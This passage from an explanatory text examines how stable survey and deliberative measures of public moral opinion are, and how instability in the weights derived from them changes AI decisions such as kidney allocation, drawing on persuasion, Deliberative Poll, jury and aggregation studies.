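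Researchers can distinguish the two accounts by asking the same people a question three times. If someone answers 2 on a five-point scale and 4 two years later, active updating predicts a third answer of about 4, and the first answer adds no information. Under settled dispositions, the first answer is as informative as the second, so the best guess is between 2 and 4. Kiley and Vaisey fitted a model combining both accounts to 183 General Social Survey questions that the same people answered three times between 2006 and 2014. Most changes did not last, which fits settled dispositions better. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on questions about public behaviour and high-profile issues. The evidence for settled dispositions is even stronger across more than 500 of the survey's questions.

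Each person in that survey took part for only about four years, which is little time for slow change to show. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six long-running panels and argues for a model in which early influences have lasting effects but people can still change later. It cites growing evidence of change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the conflict to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. That seems right, because a small lasting change in most people is compatible with large, stable differences between them. Boukes, in *World Value Survey*, describes one of the longer tests under way, a Dutch panel that follows the same people in 2012, 2020 and 2026.

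Generational replacement is too slow to explain how quickly acceptance of gay or lesbian relations rose in Gallup's surveys. If people spend about 60 years as adults, newcomers replace roughly one adult in 60 each year. In 2026, 81% of Americans aged 18 to 34 accepted these relations, compared with 48% of those aged 55 and over. With that 33-point gap, replacement would raise the average by 33 / 60 = 0.55 points a year, or less than 3 points in five years. Even a 60-point gap would raise it by only 5 points, while the actual rise was 7.4. Many adults must have changed their minds, which is consistent with Kiley and Vaisey's exception for high-profile issues. Replacement can't explain the fall from 71% to 62% since 2022 either, because it would have raised acceptance.

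Weights fitted to one person, such as a doctor, may stay useful for years if they are based on enough answers to average out day-to-day variation. Weights that represent a country need updating even if nobody changes their mind, because the population itself changes.

### When a system shifts the opinions that set it

A chatbot that gives moral advice can change public opinion as well as follow it, and several recent experiments have measured the size of this effect.

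In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of two versions of the language model GPT-4o. One version argued from moral rules and the other from overall consequences. The harmful act brought the better result in only half of the dilemmas, which let the researchers score respect for rules and concern for consequences separately. Immediately afterward, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 on rules and 0.98 on consequences, with each group leaning toward the kind of reasoning its chatbot had used. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

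The gap on rules had shrunk by about two-fifths, although the abstract calls this "only slight decay". Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered the chatbot's advice on a particular case without adopting its principles. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, tested for effects on questions the chatbot had not raised. Stronger respect for rules after talking to the rule-based version was associated with lower support for 10 of 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and compulsory organ donation. The consequence-based version had no such indirect effect.

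The persuasion experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* had a more durable effect on people's ratings of how wrong an act was than on punishment, where the effect faded. The chatbot argued for leniency if a participant had rated an act above the midpoint of a nine-point scale, and for strictness if the rating was below it. The lenient arguments lowered the average rating from 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. The strict arguments raised the average from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle even without persuasion, and the control condition would hide this drift because it mixed high and low ratings. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. The sizes of the effects remain uncertain because the experiment had only 53 participants, 26 of whom provided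 the data on strictness.

Written advice can change moral judgments without any conversation. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, showed 1,269 people a short answer that ChatGPT had written in 2022, then asked them about the footbridge case. When the answer gave reasons for sacrificing one person to save five, 70% approved of pushing a person off the bridge, compared with 27% when it gave reasons against the sacrifice. Removing the reasons made no significant difference (77% and 23%), and neither did attributing the advice to an unnamed moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that helps them out of a dilemma.

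Reasons did seem to matter in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026). Its 165 participants in Russia judged 18 dilemmas alone, after hearing a supposed AI (recordings in a robotic voice), or after hearing other people who were secretly working with the researchers. When the "AI" gave a sentence or two of justification, it influenced participants nearly as much as the unanimous group did, and clearly more than when it gave none. However, the measure is hard to interpret because Venerina and colleagues treat a smaller distance from "predicted" answers as more conformity, but say that those answers came from the group that received no advice. Krügel and colleagues' larger experiment, which simply compared approval rates, is better evidence on the role of reasons.

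Because of these effects, if a system takes its rules from public opinion and then advises the public, the next survey partly measures the system's own influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 52% of people would answer yes to a neutrally worded moral question, and that a chatbot advises whatever the majority says. The chatbot advises yes if the first survey uses neutral wording, but no if the wording lowers the result by four points, to 48%. Each year, a fifth of the people who disagree with its advice come to agree with it.

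| Time | People who would say yes after neutral wording | People who would say yes after slanted wording |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 52% | 52% |
| After one year | 62% | 42% |
| After two years | 69% | 33% |
| After three years | 75% | 27% |

A small framing effect has grown into opposite majorities, and later surveys will show majority support for whichever rule the chatbot started with. The assumed influence isn't extreme for a single piece of advice. If some people adopt whatever advice they get and the rest ignore it, the gap between 70% and 27% in Krügel and colleagues' experiment implies that 43% adopted it. Outside an experiment, people also hear from friends, newspapers and other chatbots, so any one system's yearly influence could be much weaker.

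A program that follows the average weight instead of the majority avoids this runaway, but it can still make a mistake permanent. For example, people's true average weight per child might be 0.40 when a faulty survey sets the program at 0.50. If the program moves opinion one-fifth of the way toward its own weight, the average becomes 0.42. A new, accurate survey then finds 0.42, and the designer updates the program to match. Nothing pulls opinion back to 0.40, and the mistake is hard to notice because the program and the public now agree.

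To keep a system from influencing the survey answers used to set its weights, a designer could withhold its moral advice from a randomly chosen group and survey that group separately. This is feasible for a new product but harder for ChatGPT, which has an estimated 900 million weekly users, because people in the group would still hear its advice from others. Software that matches kidneys to patients and doesn't give the public advice should have far less influence on the opinions behind its weights.

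## Experiments with deliberation

Conversations with other people can change moral opinions as much as conversations with a chatbot, and some researchers deliberately use them to do so. In a deliberative method, participants receive information and exchange reasons before giving their judgment. The aim is to find out what people would think if they had time and good information, whereas survey answers can take only a few seconds. More time alone may not help much, since the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study showed the usual order effects even when instructed to reflect.

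### A Deliberative Poll, step by step

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, an event that used the Deliberative Poll format. The research organisation NORC recruited 526 registered voters by stratified random sampling, which draws people at random from separate parts of the population so that the sample resembles the whole. It recruited a control group of 844 from the same national panel.

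Before the event, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The proposals covered immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Participants then received a briefing with the best arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views had checked the briefing.

In September 2019 the participants spent a long weekend in Dallas. For each of the five subjects, they talked for 90 minutes in groups of about 13 and agreed on questions. They then put these to a panel of competing experts in a second 90-minute session. Trained moderators raised arguments from both sides without giving their own views. Before going home, all but three participants filled in the questionnaire again. The control group answered it at about the same times, but received no briefing and had no discussions.

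Participants never voted in front of each other and didn't have to agree on anything, and their final questionnaires were confidential. These measures were meant to reduce the pressure to follow the group. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised. On these, at least 15% of each party had given the most extreme rating possible, at opposite ends of the scale, and most of the others who took a side were on the same side as those members of their party. The table gives the average ratings for the five immigration proposals in this class.

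| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3, 2.4 | 7.1, 4.7 | 3.8, 2.3 |
| Send aid to Central America | 7.5, 7.2 | 3.8, 4.7 | 3.7, 2.5 |
| Give more visas to low-skilled workers | 7.3, 8.2 | 4.5, 6.4 | 2.8, 1.8 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7, 9.3 | 4.6, 6.1 | 4.1, 3.1 |
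| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | 3.3, 2.4 | 7.9, 5.3 | 4.7, 2.9 |

These are large changes for one weekend, and the control group's views barely changed. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. On four of the five proposals, Democrats moved further towards their own end of the scale, and the gap between the parties shrank because Republicans moved even more in the same direction. However, the gap on the Green New Deal, a plan for heavy investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, rose from 4.6 to 5.0, but the change was not statistically significant.

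Fishkin and colleagues also report results for people whose first rating was 0 or 10. These need some caution because extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 later gave it 6.5 on average, which seems far too big a drop to be explained by that drift. Democrats who had given it a 0 moved to 0.7, which could easily be noise.

Comparing participants with the control group measures the effect of the weekend as a whole, so it can't show which part mattered. Fishkin and colleagues argue that discussion was essential, because earlier Deliberative Polls had found little or no change among people who only received information. But that evidence compares discussion with reading a booklet, and researchers have rarely compared discussion with an equally serious effort to think the matter through alone.

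### Ten months later

The new opinions mostly didn't last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Over the weekend, the average participant moved left on four subjects and right on the economy. By July 2020 the scores had moved much of the way back, and after adjusting for changes in the control group, the weekend no longer seemed to affect them.

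Changes in opinion after deliberation can partly fade within a few months. During a weekend of deliberation on election rules, Republican support for online voter registration rose from 30% to 48%, but three months later it had fallen to 38%.

Fishkin and colleagues don't think this undermines the method. They see a Deliberative Poll as a consultation that records what a sample of the public thinks while the arguments are fresh. They expect people to forget the arguments and return to their usual friends and news sources. This defence is reasonable, but it means a designer can't describe the result as the participants' lasting view. If a program used weights collected on the last day of a deliberation weekend, many participants might disagree with the program by the following summer.

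Kiley and Vaisey found a similar pattern of settled dispositions in American opinion surveys, where most changes were temporary. People may return to their original opinions because they have forgotten a good argument, so the pattern doesn't show that those opinions were better.

The participants did differ from the control group in other ways a year later. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 in the control group, and participants followed the campaign more closely. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference in voting to a lasting rise in political engagement. It is odd that a weekend should change how people vote after its effect on their policy views has gone. The explanation also rests on a statistical analysis that assumes no unmeasured factor affected both engagement and the vote.

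### Would a second panel agree?

Before using a panel's result, a designer would want to know whether another panel would have reached the same one. Panels are small, so some will disagree by chance. Suppose 55% of a population favours one of two rules, each panel is a simple random sample, and discussion changes nobody's mind. If q is the chance that a panel has a majority for the less popular rule, the chance that two panels disagree is 2q(1 − q).

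| Panel size | Comparable to | Margin of error | Chance of the wrong majority | Chance that two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | a citizens' jury | ±20 points | 31% | 43% |
| 161 | British Columbia's citizens' assembly | ±8 points | 10% | 18% |
| 523 | America in One Room | ±4 points | 1% | 2% |

Two citizens' juries would disagree almost as often as two coins. Larger panels do much better, but discussion reduces the advantage of their size, because members of the same small group hear the same arguments and influence each other. The usual correction is:

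effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of participants, m is the size of each small group, and ρ is the correlation between the answers of two people in the same group. With groups of 13 and an invented correlation of 0.05, 523 participants give as much information as about 327 independent people. The margin of error rises from ±4.3 to ±5.4 points.

Direct tests of parallel panels are scarce. The most informative use mock juries, because researchers can show many juries the same case. In 2000 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which more than 3,000 people, in over 500 juries, decided how much a company should pay as punishment. The juries usually set a higher sum than their median member had wanted before discussion, and discussion did not make the sums for a given case more predictable. When jurors rated how severe the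 punishment should be, discussion made harsh juries harsher and lenient ones more lenient. A jury of six strangers choosing a sum of money is very different from a panel that spends a weekend with a moderator and experts, but the experiment shows that discussion alone doesn't guarantee that panels will agree.

Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, tested whether the same online jury would decide similar cases consistently. They reconvened each jury to judge a similar case and changed everyone's pseudonym so that members wouldn't realise they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals. The researchers had expected less consistency because they thought early remarks would send the discussion in different directions each time. Combining people's views without discussion gave less consistent results.

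An article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, reports 63% consistency for the juries and 46% for hypothetical groups formed by combining votes, based on 1,403 people and 259 online trials. The article concludes that groups are more consistent than individuals, but Hu and colleagues' own summary describes groups and individuals as equally consistent.

Part of the juries' consistency came from group polarisation: discussion strengthened the opinion most members had started with. This can make each jury's verdict more stable while making different juries less alike. If one jury of 12 begins with seven members in favour and another with five, discussion may take the first to 12 and the second to zero. Each jury may well repeat its verdict a week later, but the two verdicts are opposite because of an initial difference of two votes.

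### How small groups reach agreement

Many methods ask a group for a single answer, unlike a Deliberative Poll, where participants don't need to agree. Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, studied how groups arrive at one. They analysed data from 3,288 audience members at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and 582 at a TED conference in Vancouver. Participants heard stories such as one about parents who smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill the whole family. They rated how acceptable the act was from 0 to 10 and how confident they felt. Then they had two minutes in groups of three to agree on a rating, if they could.

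Groups agreed more often when their members' initial ratings were close together. They also agreed more often when the middle member's rating was about halfway between the other two, and when that member was confident and the members at the extremes were less confident. Navajas and colleagues call the confident people in the middle "confident grays" and think they act as mediators. This is plausible, but the researchers did not assign confidence at random, so people who hold moderate views confidently may differ in other ways, such as being better talkers.

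The middle member also had the most influence on the group's rating, more than simple averaging would predict. For example, three people who begin at 0, 9 and 10 average 6.3, but a group dominated by its middle member would settle nearer to 9. Asking groups for a consensus is therefore itself a way of aggregating ratings, closer to taking the median than to the averaging in Noothigattu and colleagues' car system. A designer who switches from individual to group ratings may get a different number even if the discussion persuades nobody.

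In Buenos Aires, participants also gave a private rating afterwards, which helps to show whether they had been persuaded. In groups that agreed, each extra point in the starting rating of the member at one extreme raised the final rating of the member at the other extreme by about a third of a point. This influence did not appear in groups that failed to agree, or in made-up groups drawn from 98 students who had rated the stories twice without discussing them. Agreement therefore went together with some private change of mind, though this may be because people who were open to persuasion found it easier to agree.

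Discussion didn't reliably make groups more moderate. The average rating became more extreme in 41.1% of the debates and less extreme in 42.5%. Groups that became more moderate moved somewhat further (1.49 points) than groups that became more extreme (1.11). Fishkin and colleagues think that balanced briefings, moderators and confidential answers protect a Deliberative Poll from polarisation. Comparing the two experiments can't show which of these precautions works, because they differ in almost every respect, including the length of discussion (two minutes in one, a whole weekend in the other).

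### Groups and sacrificial dilemmas

Several experiments have tested whether groups are more willing than individuals to harm one person for the sake of several. In one line of Keshmirian's doctoral research, groups of four or five people judged moral dilemmas privately, then discussed them and agreed on a judgment, then judged them privately again. The groups found the sacrifice acceptable more often than their members had beforehand. When the members judged alone again, they were less accepting than their group had been, which suggests that the discussion hadn't really convinced them.

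*Compromising on Moral Issues*, a 2025 conference paper, reports evidence against this shift. Participants rated separately whether making the sacrifice was acceptable and whether it was required, and did the same for refusing to make it. After discussion, groups rated both options as more acceptable and neither as more required, settling on what every member could tolerate.

This may explain the earlier result. If a survey asks only whether the sacrifice is acceptable, a group that has become more tolerant of everything will seem more willing to accept sacrifice. The same group might show no change if it had to choose between the two options. In the later experiment, unlike in the earlier one, the groups' judgments also changed what members thought when they were alone again.

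If groups do accept more sacrifices, it may be because they care more about the number of lives saved, care less about the rule against killing, or are more willing to act than to do nothing. An ordinary trolley case can't separate these reasons, because pushing the person saves more lives, breaks the rule and involves action all at once. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* describes an attempt to separate them with a computational model. The difference matters for an AI system because more concern for numbers would mean a larger weight per life, while a preference for action has no bearing on how much a life should count.

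### Discussion and the briefing as a frame

Few studies have directly tested whether discussion reduces framing effects, and the clearest are about 20 years old. In an experiment published in 2004, the political scientist James Druckman gave people problems like the disease problem, described in terms of either gains or losses. Some then talked in groups whose members had all read the same version, and others in groups whose members had read different versions. Discussion greatly reduced the framing effects in the mixed groups, but reduced them much less in the others. Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had found a similar pattern the year before with newspaper articles about campaign finance.

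This is encouraging for discussion but a problem for most deliberative events, where everyone receives the same booklet. If the booklet on a new kidney policy gives the chance that the organ will fail, no participant will have read about the chance that it will work. The experts and moderators will probably use the same description. Organisers could deal with this cheaply by giving half of each small group one wording and half the other. If they also gave some groups only the first wording and others only the second, they could measure how much of the framing effect remains after discussion.

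A briefing can favour an outcome even when it gives equally strong arguments on both sides, because it also defines the question. For example, a booklet might present arguments for and against giving parents priority for kidneys. A participant who thinks the program should never consider a patient's family can use the arguments against, but the booklet still treats family as a legitimate factor to weigh. Critics of deliberative events therefore want organisers to include competing descriptions of the problem as well as competing arguments, and to let participants redefine the problem as they go.

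The rules of a discussion also affect how much people change their opinions. In *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) had people in Geneva discuss whether foreigners should have more political rights. Some had to take a position at the start, some did not, and others had time to reflect first. Opinions changed most among those who didn't take a position at the start. However, these people learned nothing measurable, their discussions were poor, and they were the most influenced by their group. A large change of opinion is therefore weak evidence that people have weighed the reasons well.

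Deliberation doesn't always push opinion in one political direction either. In an online experiment on the same subject with almost 300 people in Germany, discussion made participants who already disliked the idea more sceptical, though they could name more arguments and handle them in a more complex way.

### Time, samples and results

The costs of a Deliberative Poll and an ordinary survey are difficult to compare without the organisers' accounts, but the schedule allows a rough comparison of participants' time. Five subjects with two 90-minute sessions each take 15 hours per participant, not counting travel. A session of Keswani and colleagues' kidney survey took about 22 minutes, so roughly 41 sessions would fit into the same 15 hours. A Deliberative Poll also has to pay for hotels, flights, moderators and experts. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues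 investigate whether an automated online version could bring deliberation to many more people.

The longer format covers fewer items. Participants had 15 hours for 47 proposals, or about 19 minutes per proposal, whereas Keswani and colleagues' participants judged 60 pairs of patients in a single short session. No panel could discuss enough pairs one by one to fit eight weights. A panel could instead discuss the features in general, such as whether dependents should count, and each member could then judge the pairs privately.

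| Test | One-off online survey | Deliberative Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Same people later | In one study, 14% of answers to sacrificial dilemmas changed sides in a week | Opinions had largely gone back after ten months |
| Different people | Large samples make chance differences small | Hardly any direct tests, and groups add to the error |
| Framing | Clear effects in many experiments | Few tests of discussion, which helped most when people had read different versions |
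| Who takes part | Often volunteers or paid panel members | A random sample, minus those who won't give up a weekend |
| Time per person | Minutes | About 15 hours of sessions |
| Usual result | Choices that software can turn into weights | Ratings of proposals, plus reasons |

Organisers could remove the limitation in the last row by ending the weekend with a set of pairwise comparisons and giving the same set to a control group. They would then have weights from before and after deliberation, and could see whether people answer repeated pairs more consistently after discussing them. In America in One Room, participants rated each proposal separately, so they could favour both lower taxes and higher spending without choosing between them.

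The strongest advantage of a Deliberative Poll over the Moral Machine, whose players were mostly young men, is that its sample is more representative. But self-selection also distorts a random sample if many of the people invited decline. Fishkin and colleagues found no significant differences between participants and controls on five of seven questions about general political knowledge, and hardly any in how they regarded people who disagreed with them. This is reassuring, but people who agree to spend a weekend talking to strangers could still differ from others in ways that nobody measured.

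### Deliberative methods for AI

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has also used Deliberative Polling for questions about AI. A 2023 forum with Meta brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. A 2025 forum with several technology companies dealt with AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. The forums' main results are the shares of participants who support each proposal before and after discussion. A company can use these results to choose a policy, but someone still has to work out how a model should behave under it.

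The Collective Intelligence Project, which helped to run Collective Constitutional AI, also runs Global Dialogues, a repeated exercise in which about 1,000 people from many countries answer questions about AI and respond to each other's statements. This is closer to a survey than to a weekend of discussion. The results are the participants' answers and a record of which statements have support across different groups. Neither format produces a number for how much one consideration should count against another.

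Another approach uses AI to run the deliberation. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, drafts statements that a small group might endorse. Each member first writes an opinion. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings and picks the top statement. Members then criticise it, and the system writes a revised version.

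In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Group members' views also moved closer together, and a representative sample of about 200 people gave similar results. But the participants didn't talk directly to one another, so they could respond to other people's reasons only through the machine's drafts. The result is a paragraph of text, which can be used to guide a chatbot on a subject, but a program that ranks kidney patients can't calculate anything from it. A statement can also win support by being vague about a trade-off that a weight would have to settle.

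Klingefjord and colleagues propose a different result, a moral graph, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Each link in the graph consists of a context and two values, the second of which people consider wiser in that context. A value here is a description of what someone pays attention to when making a choice. For example, when a teenager asks for advice about an unwanted pregnancy, one value might be about following a religious rule and another about helping her see what matters to her.

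To build the graph, a chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult request and writes a card describing the value behind the answer. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another has become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive requests, and 89% of participants thought the graph was fair, including people whose own value was not judged wisest.

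A designer can learn from a link in the graph that one value is wiser than another in a certain conversation, but not how much of one to give up for the other. Majority judgments can also be circular, with B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C, so that no value comes first. The method has its own framing problems, because a chatbot writes the cards and the word "wiser" suggests that changing from one value to another can be progress. A trial with one sample can't show whether a second sample would produce the same graph.

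Simulated assemblies come closest to producing weights. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave a language model profiles based on US census data and had it play the members of a citizens' assembly. The simulated citizens discussed pairs of outcomes and chose between them. The researchers then trained another model's preferences to match the share of simulated citizens who preferred each outcome. This reduced the model's political bias, including in new scenarios.

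The method is very cheap, and its results can be used directly in training. But no real people took part in the assembly. A census profile contains a person's age, income and education, which are poor predictors of moral views. Such traits made little difference among Moral Machine players, so the language model has to generate most of what makes two simulated citizens disagree.

Groups of models also deliberate differently from groups of people. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave moral dilemmas to six language models, alone and in groups. The groups were more willing than the models alone to accept harm for a greater benefit. Human groups showed a similar shift in Keshmirian's earlier research, but for different reasons. They seem to pay more attention to the outcome, while some groups of models became less concerned about breaking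 moral rules. A simulated assembly could therefore agree with people on one dilemma and reach the opposite verdict on another, where the rule matters more than the outcome.

Rerunning the simulation with thousands more citizens would nearly eliminate sampling error, and two simulated panels would agree almost perfectly because the same model generates every citizen's answers. Researchers would therefore still need real participants to check whether those answers match the public's views.

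## How unstable weights affect an AI's decisions

The weight for a feature can differ between two surveys, or between the same survey taken before and after a weekend of discussion. A program that ranks options will often make the same choice with either weight. Its choice changes only if the difference between the weights is large enough to overcome the gap between the options' scores.

### From a shifted weight to a different choice

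In the invented kidney example, patient A would gain 8 more life-years than patient B, who has two more children. With weights of 0.10 per life-year and 0.30 per child, A leads by 0.20. A new survey moves that lead according to a simple rule:

change in the gap = change in the weight × difference in the feature

If the weight per child rises by 0.15, the gap shifts by 2 × 0.15 = 0.30 in B's favour, and B now gets the kidney. If A had stood to gain 12 more life-years, A's lead would have been 0.60 and the same change would not have altered the decision. When two patients have the same number of children, the weight per child never affects the decision.

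The share of decisions that change is therefore the share of cases with small gaps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gaps between pairs of patients are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5. A new wording moves every gap by 0.4 in favour of one patient in the pair. The choice reverses only where the other patient was ahead by less than 0.4:

share reversed = Φ(0.4 / 1.5) − 0.5 = about 10.5%

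Φ is the same normal-curve function as in the voting-based car system. The lower estimate of the average framing effect is a shift of 0.4 in log-odds. The higher estimate is a shift of about 0.9, which would reverse 23% of choices.

The spread of the gaps matters just as much. A shift of 0.4 reverses only 5% of choices when the standard deviation is 3, but 29% when it is 0.5. The pairs in the survey are a poor guide to this spread, because researchers often invent them to be informative. A designer would do better to run the program on real past cases with the weights from each version of the survey and count how many decisions differ.

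The decisions that reverse are those in which the two patients' scores are closest. In the logistic choice model, a lead below 0.4 means that fewer than 60% of people would choose the leading patient, so the public might not mind much which patient the program picks. The choice would still matter a great deal to the patients, and the reversals would not affect them at random. If the survey's wording raises the weight per child, everyone who loses a kidney because of it has fewer children than the patient who gets it.

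### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

Random slips shrink the weights, but this can change a decision only if one weight shrinks more than the other. If both weights in the example fall by 30%, to 0.07 per life-year and 0.21 per child, A's lead falls from 0.20 to 0.14 and A still gets the kidney.

A framing error that affects all respondents has a different effect. Suppose 45% of people would choose A after reading a neutral description. Survey wording that adds 0.4 to the log-odds for A would raise that share to about 55%, a majority.

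| Respondents | Chance of a majority for A, neutral wording | Chance of a majority for A, slanted wording |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 69% |
| 101 | 16% | 84% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | 99.9% |

With the slanted wording, recruiting more people only makes the wrong result more certain. Even combining 1.3 million people's answers, as Noothigattu and colleagues did, would not remove such an error.

A system that copies the distribution of survey answers also copies the respondents' mistakes. Suppose everybody prefers A, but 2% of answers are misclicks on B. A program that follows the majority always picks A, while one that chooses at random in proportion to the answers picks B in one case out of 50 on average, although nobody prefers B.

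### When rough weights are good enough

Psychologists have known for decades that precise weights often matter less than people expect. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) examines predictions that combine several measures, such as test scores and earlier grades. Dawes calls a model improper if its weights are not those that best fit the data. For each of five problems, Dawes and Corrigan built 10,000 models with random weights, fixing only whether each measure raised or lowered the prediction.

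In one of the problems, 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. The random weights averaged 0.51, and equal weights reached 0.60. Weights fitted by regression reached 0.57 on new data. Equal weights beat fitted ones in three of the four problems for which Dawes gives both figures. The exception was telling neurosis from psychosis, where the fitted weights did better (0.46 to 0.34).

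Dawes explains this with what other researchers had called a flat maximum, meaning that moderate departures from the best weights barely change the result. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample, and he estimates that they may need 15 or 20 observations per feature before they outperform equal weights on new data. Keswani and colleagues had 60 answers for eight features, and the average Moral Machine visitor gave about 14 answers for 23 features. Dawes's estimate concerns numerical predictions and may not apply exactly to choices between patients, but it suggests that equal weights could do about as well as many of the individual models in this field.

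However, two sets of weights can predict almost equally well and still disagree about many individual cases. Dawes mentions that the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. If X and Y are normally distributed, the two rules will pick different options in about 20% of pairs. More generally, if r is the correlation between the two features:

correlation of the scores = (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

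share of pairs decided differently = arccos(correlation of the scores) / 180°

| Correlation between the features | Correlation between the scores | Pairs decided differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 20% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 33% |
| −0.8 | 0 | 50% |

Dawes notes that different weightings seem to agree in general only if the features are not negatively correlated. In the bottom row, the two rules agree no more often than they would by chance. This could happen in kidney allocation if, for instance, the patients who had waited longest nearly always had the fewest life-years to gain.

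His best-known example shows both sides of the argument. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and policymakers could not agree how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Hammond and Adelman proposed equal weights and had ballistics experts rate the bullets. They found one that was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause injury than the bullet then in use, and the city adopted it. Rejecting the old bullet didn't require precise weights, because it was worse in both respects. But no other bullet was better than any of the top eight on both stopping power and harm, so choosing among those eight did require weights. Equal weights in effect gave harm roughly twice the weight of stopping power, because the two kinds of harm were counted separately even though they were almost perfectly correlated.

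Dawes always gave each feature in his models the right sign, which is easy when a high test score plainly counts in a student's favour but harder for moral weights. People disagree about whether a patient's past crimes should count at all. Most people in several car surveys wanted gender to count for nothing, so giving it an equal weight would be a serious mistake, however robust the rest of the model. Dawes also calls equal weights nonsensical unless the features are first put on a common scale, usually by dividing each by its spread. The value of a child relative to a life-year would then depend on how much the patients in the data happened to differ on those features.

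He does recommend rough weights when nobody can measure the outcome, such as a student's professional fulfilment 20 years later. But people broadly agree about which qualities help in those cases, whereas they often lack such agreement about a normative parameter.

### Averaging, voting and drawing lots

The aggregation rule determines which errors in the weights affect the decision. Suppose five people all give a life-year a weight of 0.10, but give a child weights of 0.20, 0.30, 0.38, 0.80 and 0.90. The choice is again between 8 life-years (A) and two children, so anyone who gives a child a weight below 0.40 prefers A. The program could average the weights, follow the majority's choice, or pick one of the five people at random and follow that person's preference.

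| Situation | Averaging the weights | Majority choice | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.52 per child, so B | A, by 3 to 2 | A with a 60% chance |
| A new wording adds 0.05 to everyone's weight | 0.57 per child, so B | B, by 3 to 2 | A with a 40% chance |
| The weight of 0.90 was an error and should be 0.20 | 0.38 per child, so A | A, by 4 to 1 | A with an 80% chance |

Averaging lets two people with large weights overrule the other three. That may be right if those two care more, but people also get large fitted weights by answering consistently. Averaging also lets a single badly fitted weight change the result. Such an error doesn't change the majority choice, but that choice reverses when the new wording moves one person across the threshold. The probabilities in the random draw change by only 20 percentage points in either case.

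With many respondents, averaging and voting may rarely differ, as in the Moral Machine data, but both can ignore the same minority.

### How averaging treats a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses what happens to a minority when a program averages everyone's weights. It considers two groups, and everyone within a group has the same weights. Each group's weights are represented by an arrow in a space with one dimension per feature. Only an arrow's direction affects which option is chosen, so all arrows are given the same length. If the options vary equally in every direction, the share of pairs on which two arrows lead to different choices is the angle between them divided by 180°.

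The average arrow lies between the two groups' arrows, closer to the majority's. The minority wins the following share of the disputed cases:

angle between the average and the majority / angle between the minority and the majority

The results below come from applying this formula to minorities of three sizes.

| Pairs on which the groups disagree | Won by a 10% minority | Won by a 30% minority | Won by a 40% minority |
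|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 9% | 28% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% | 26% | 37% |
| 67% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| 83% | 2% | 13% | 26% |

Averaging always gives the minority less influence over the direction than its share of the population, and the shortfall is largest when the two groups disagree most. When their arrows point in nearly opposite directions, most of the minority's influence cancels part of the majority's and leaves the direction almost unchanged.

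People who know how the program works can also exaggerate the weights they report. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever weights the minority reports, the majority can report weights that make the average match its own true position. In any stable outcome, where neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. If the groups are nearly opposed and similar in size, there is no stable outcome.

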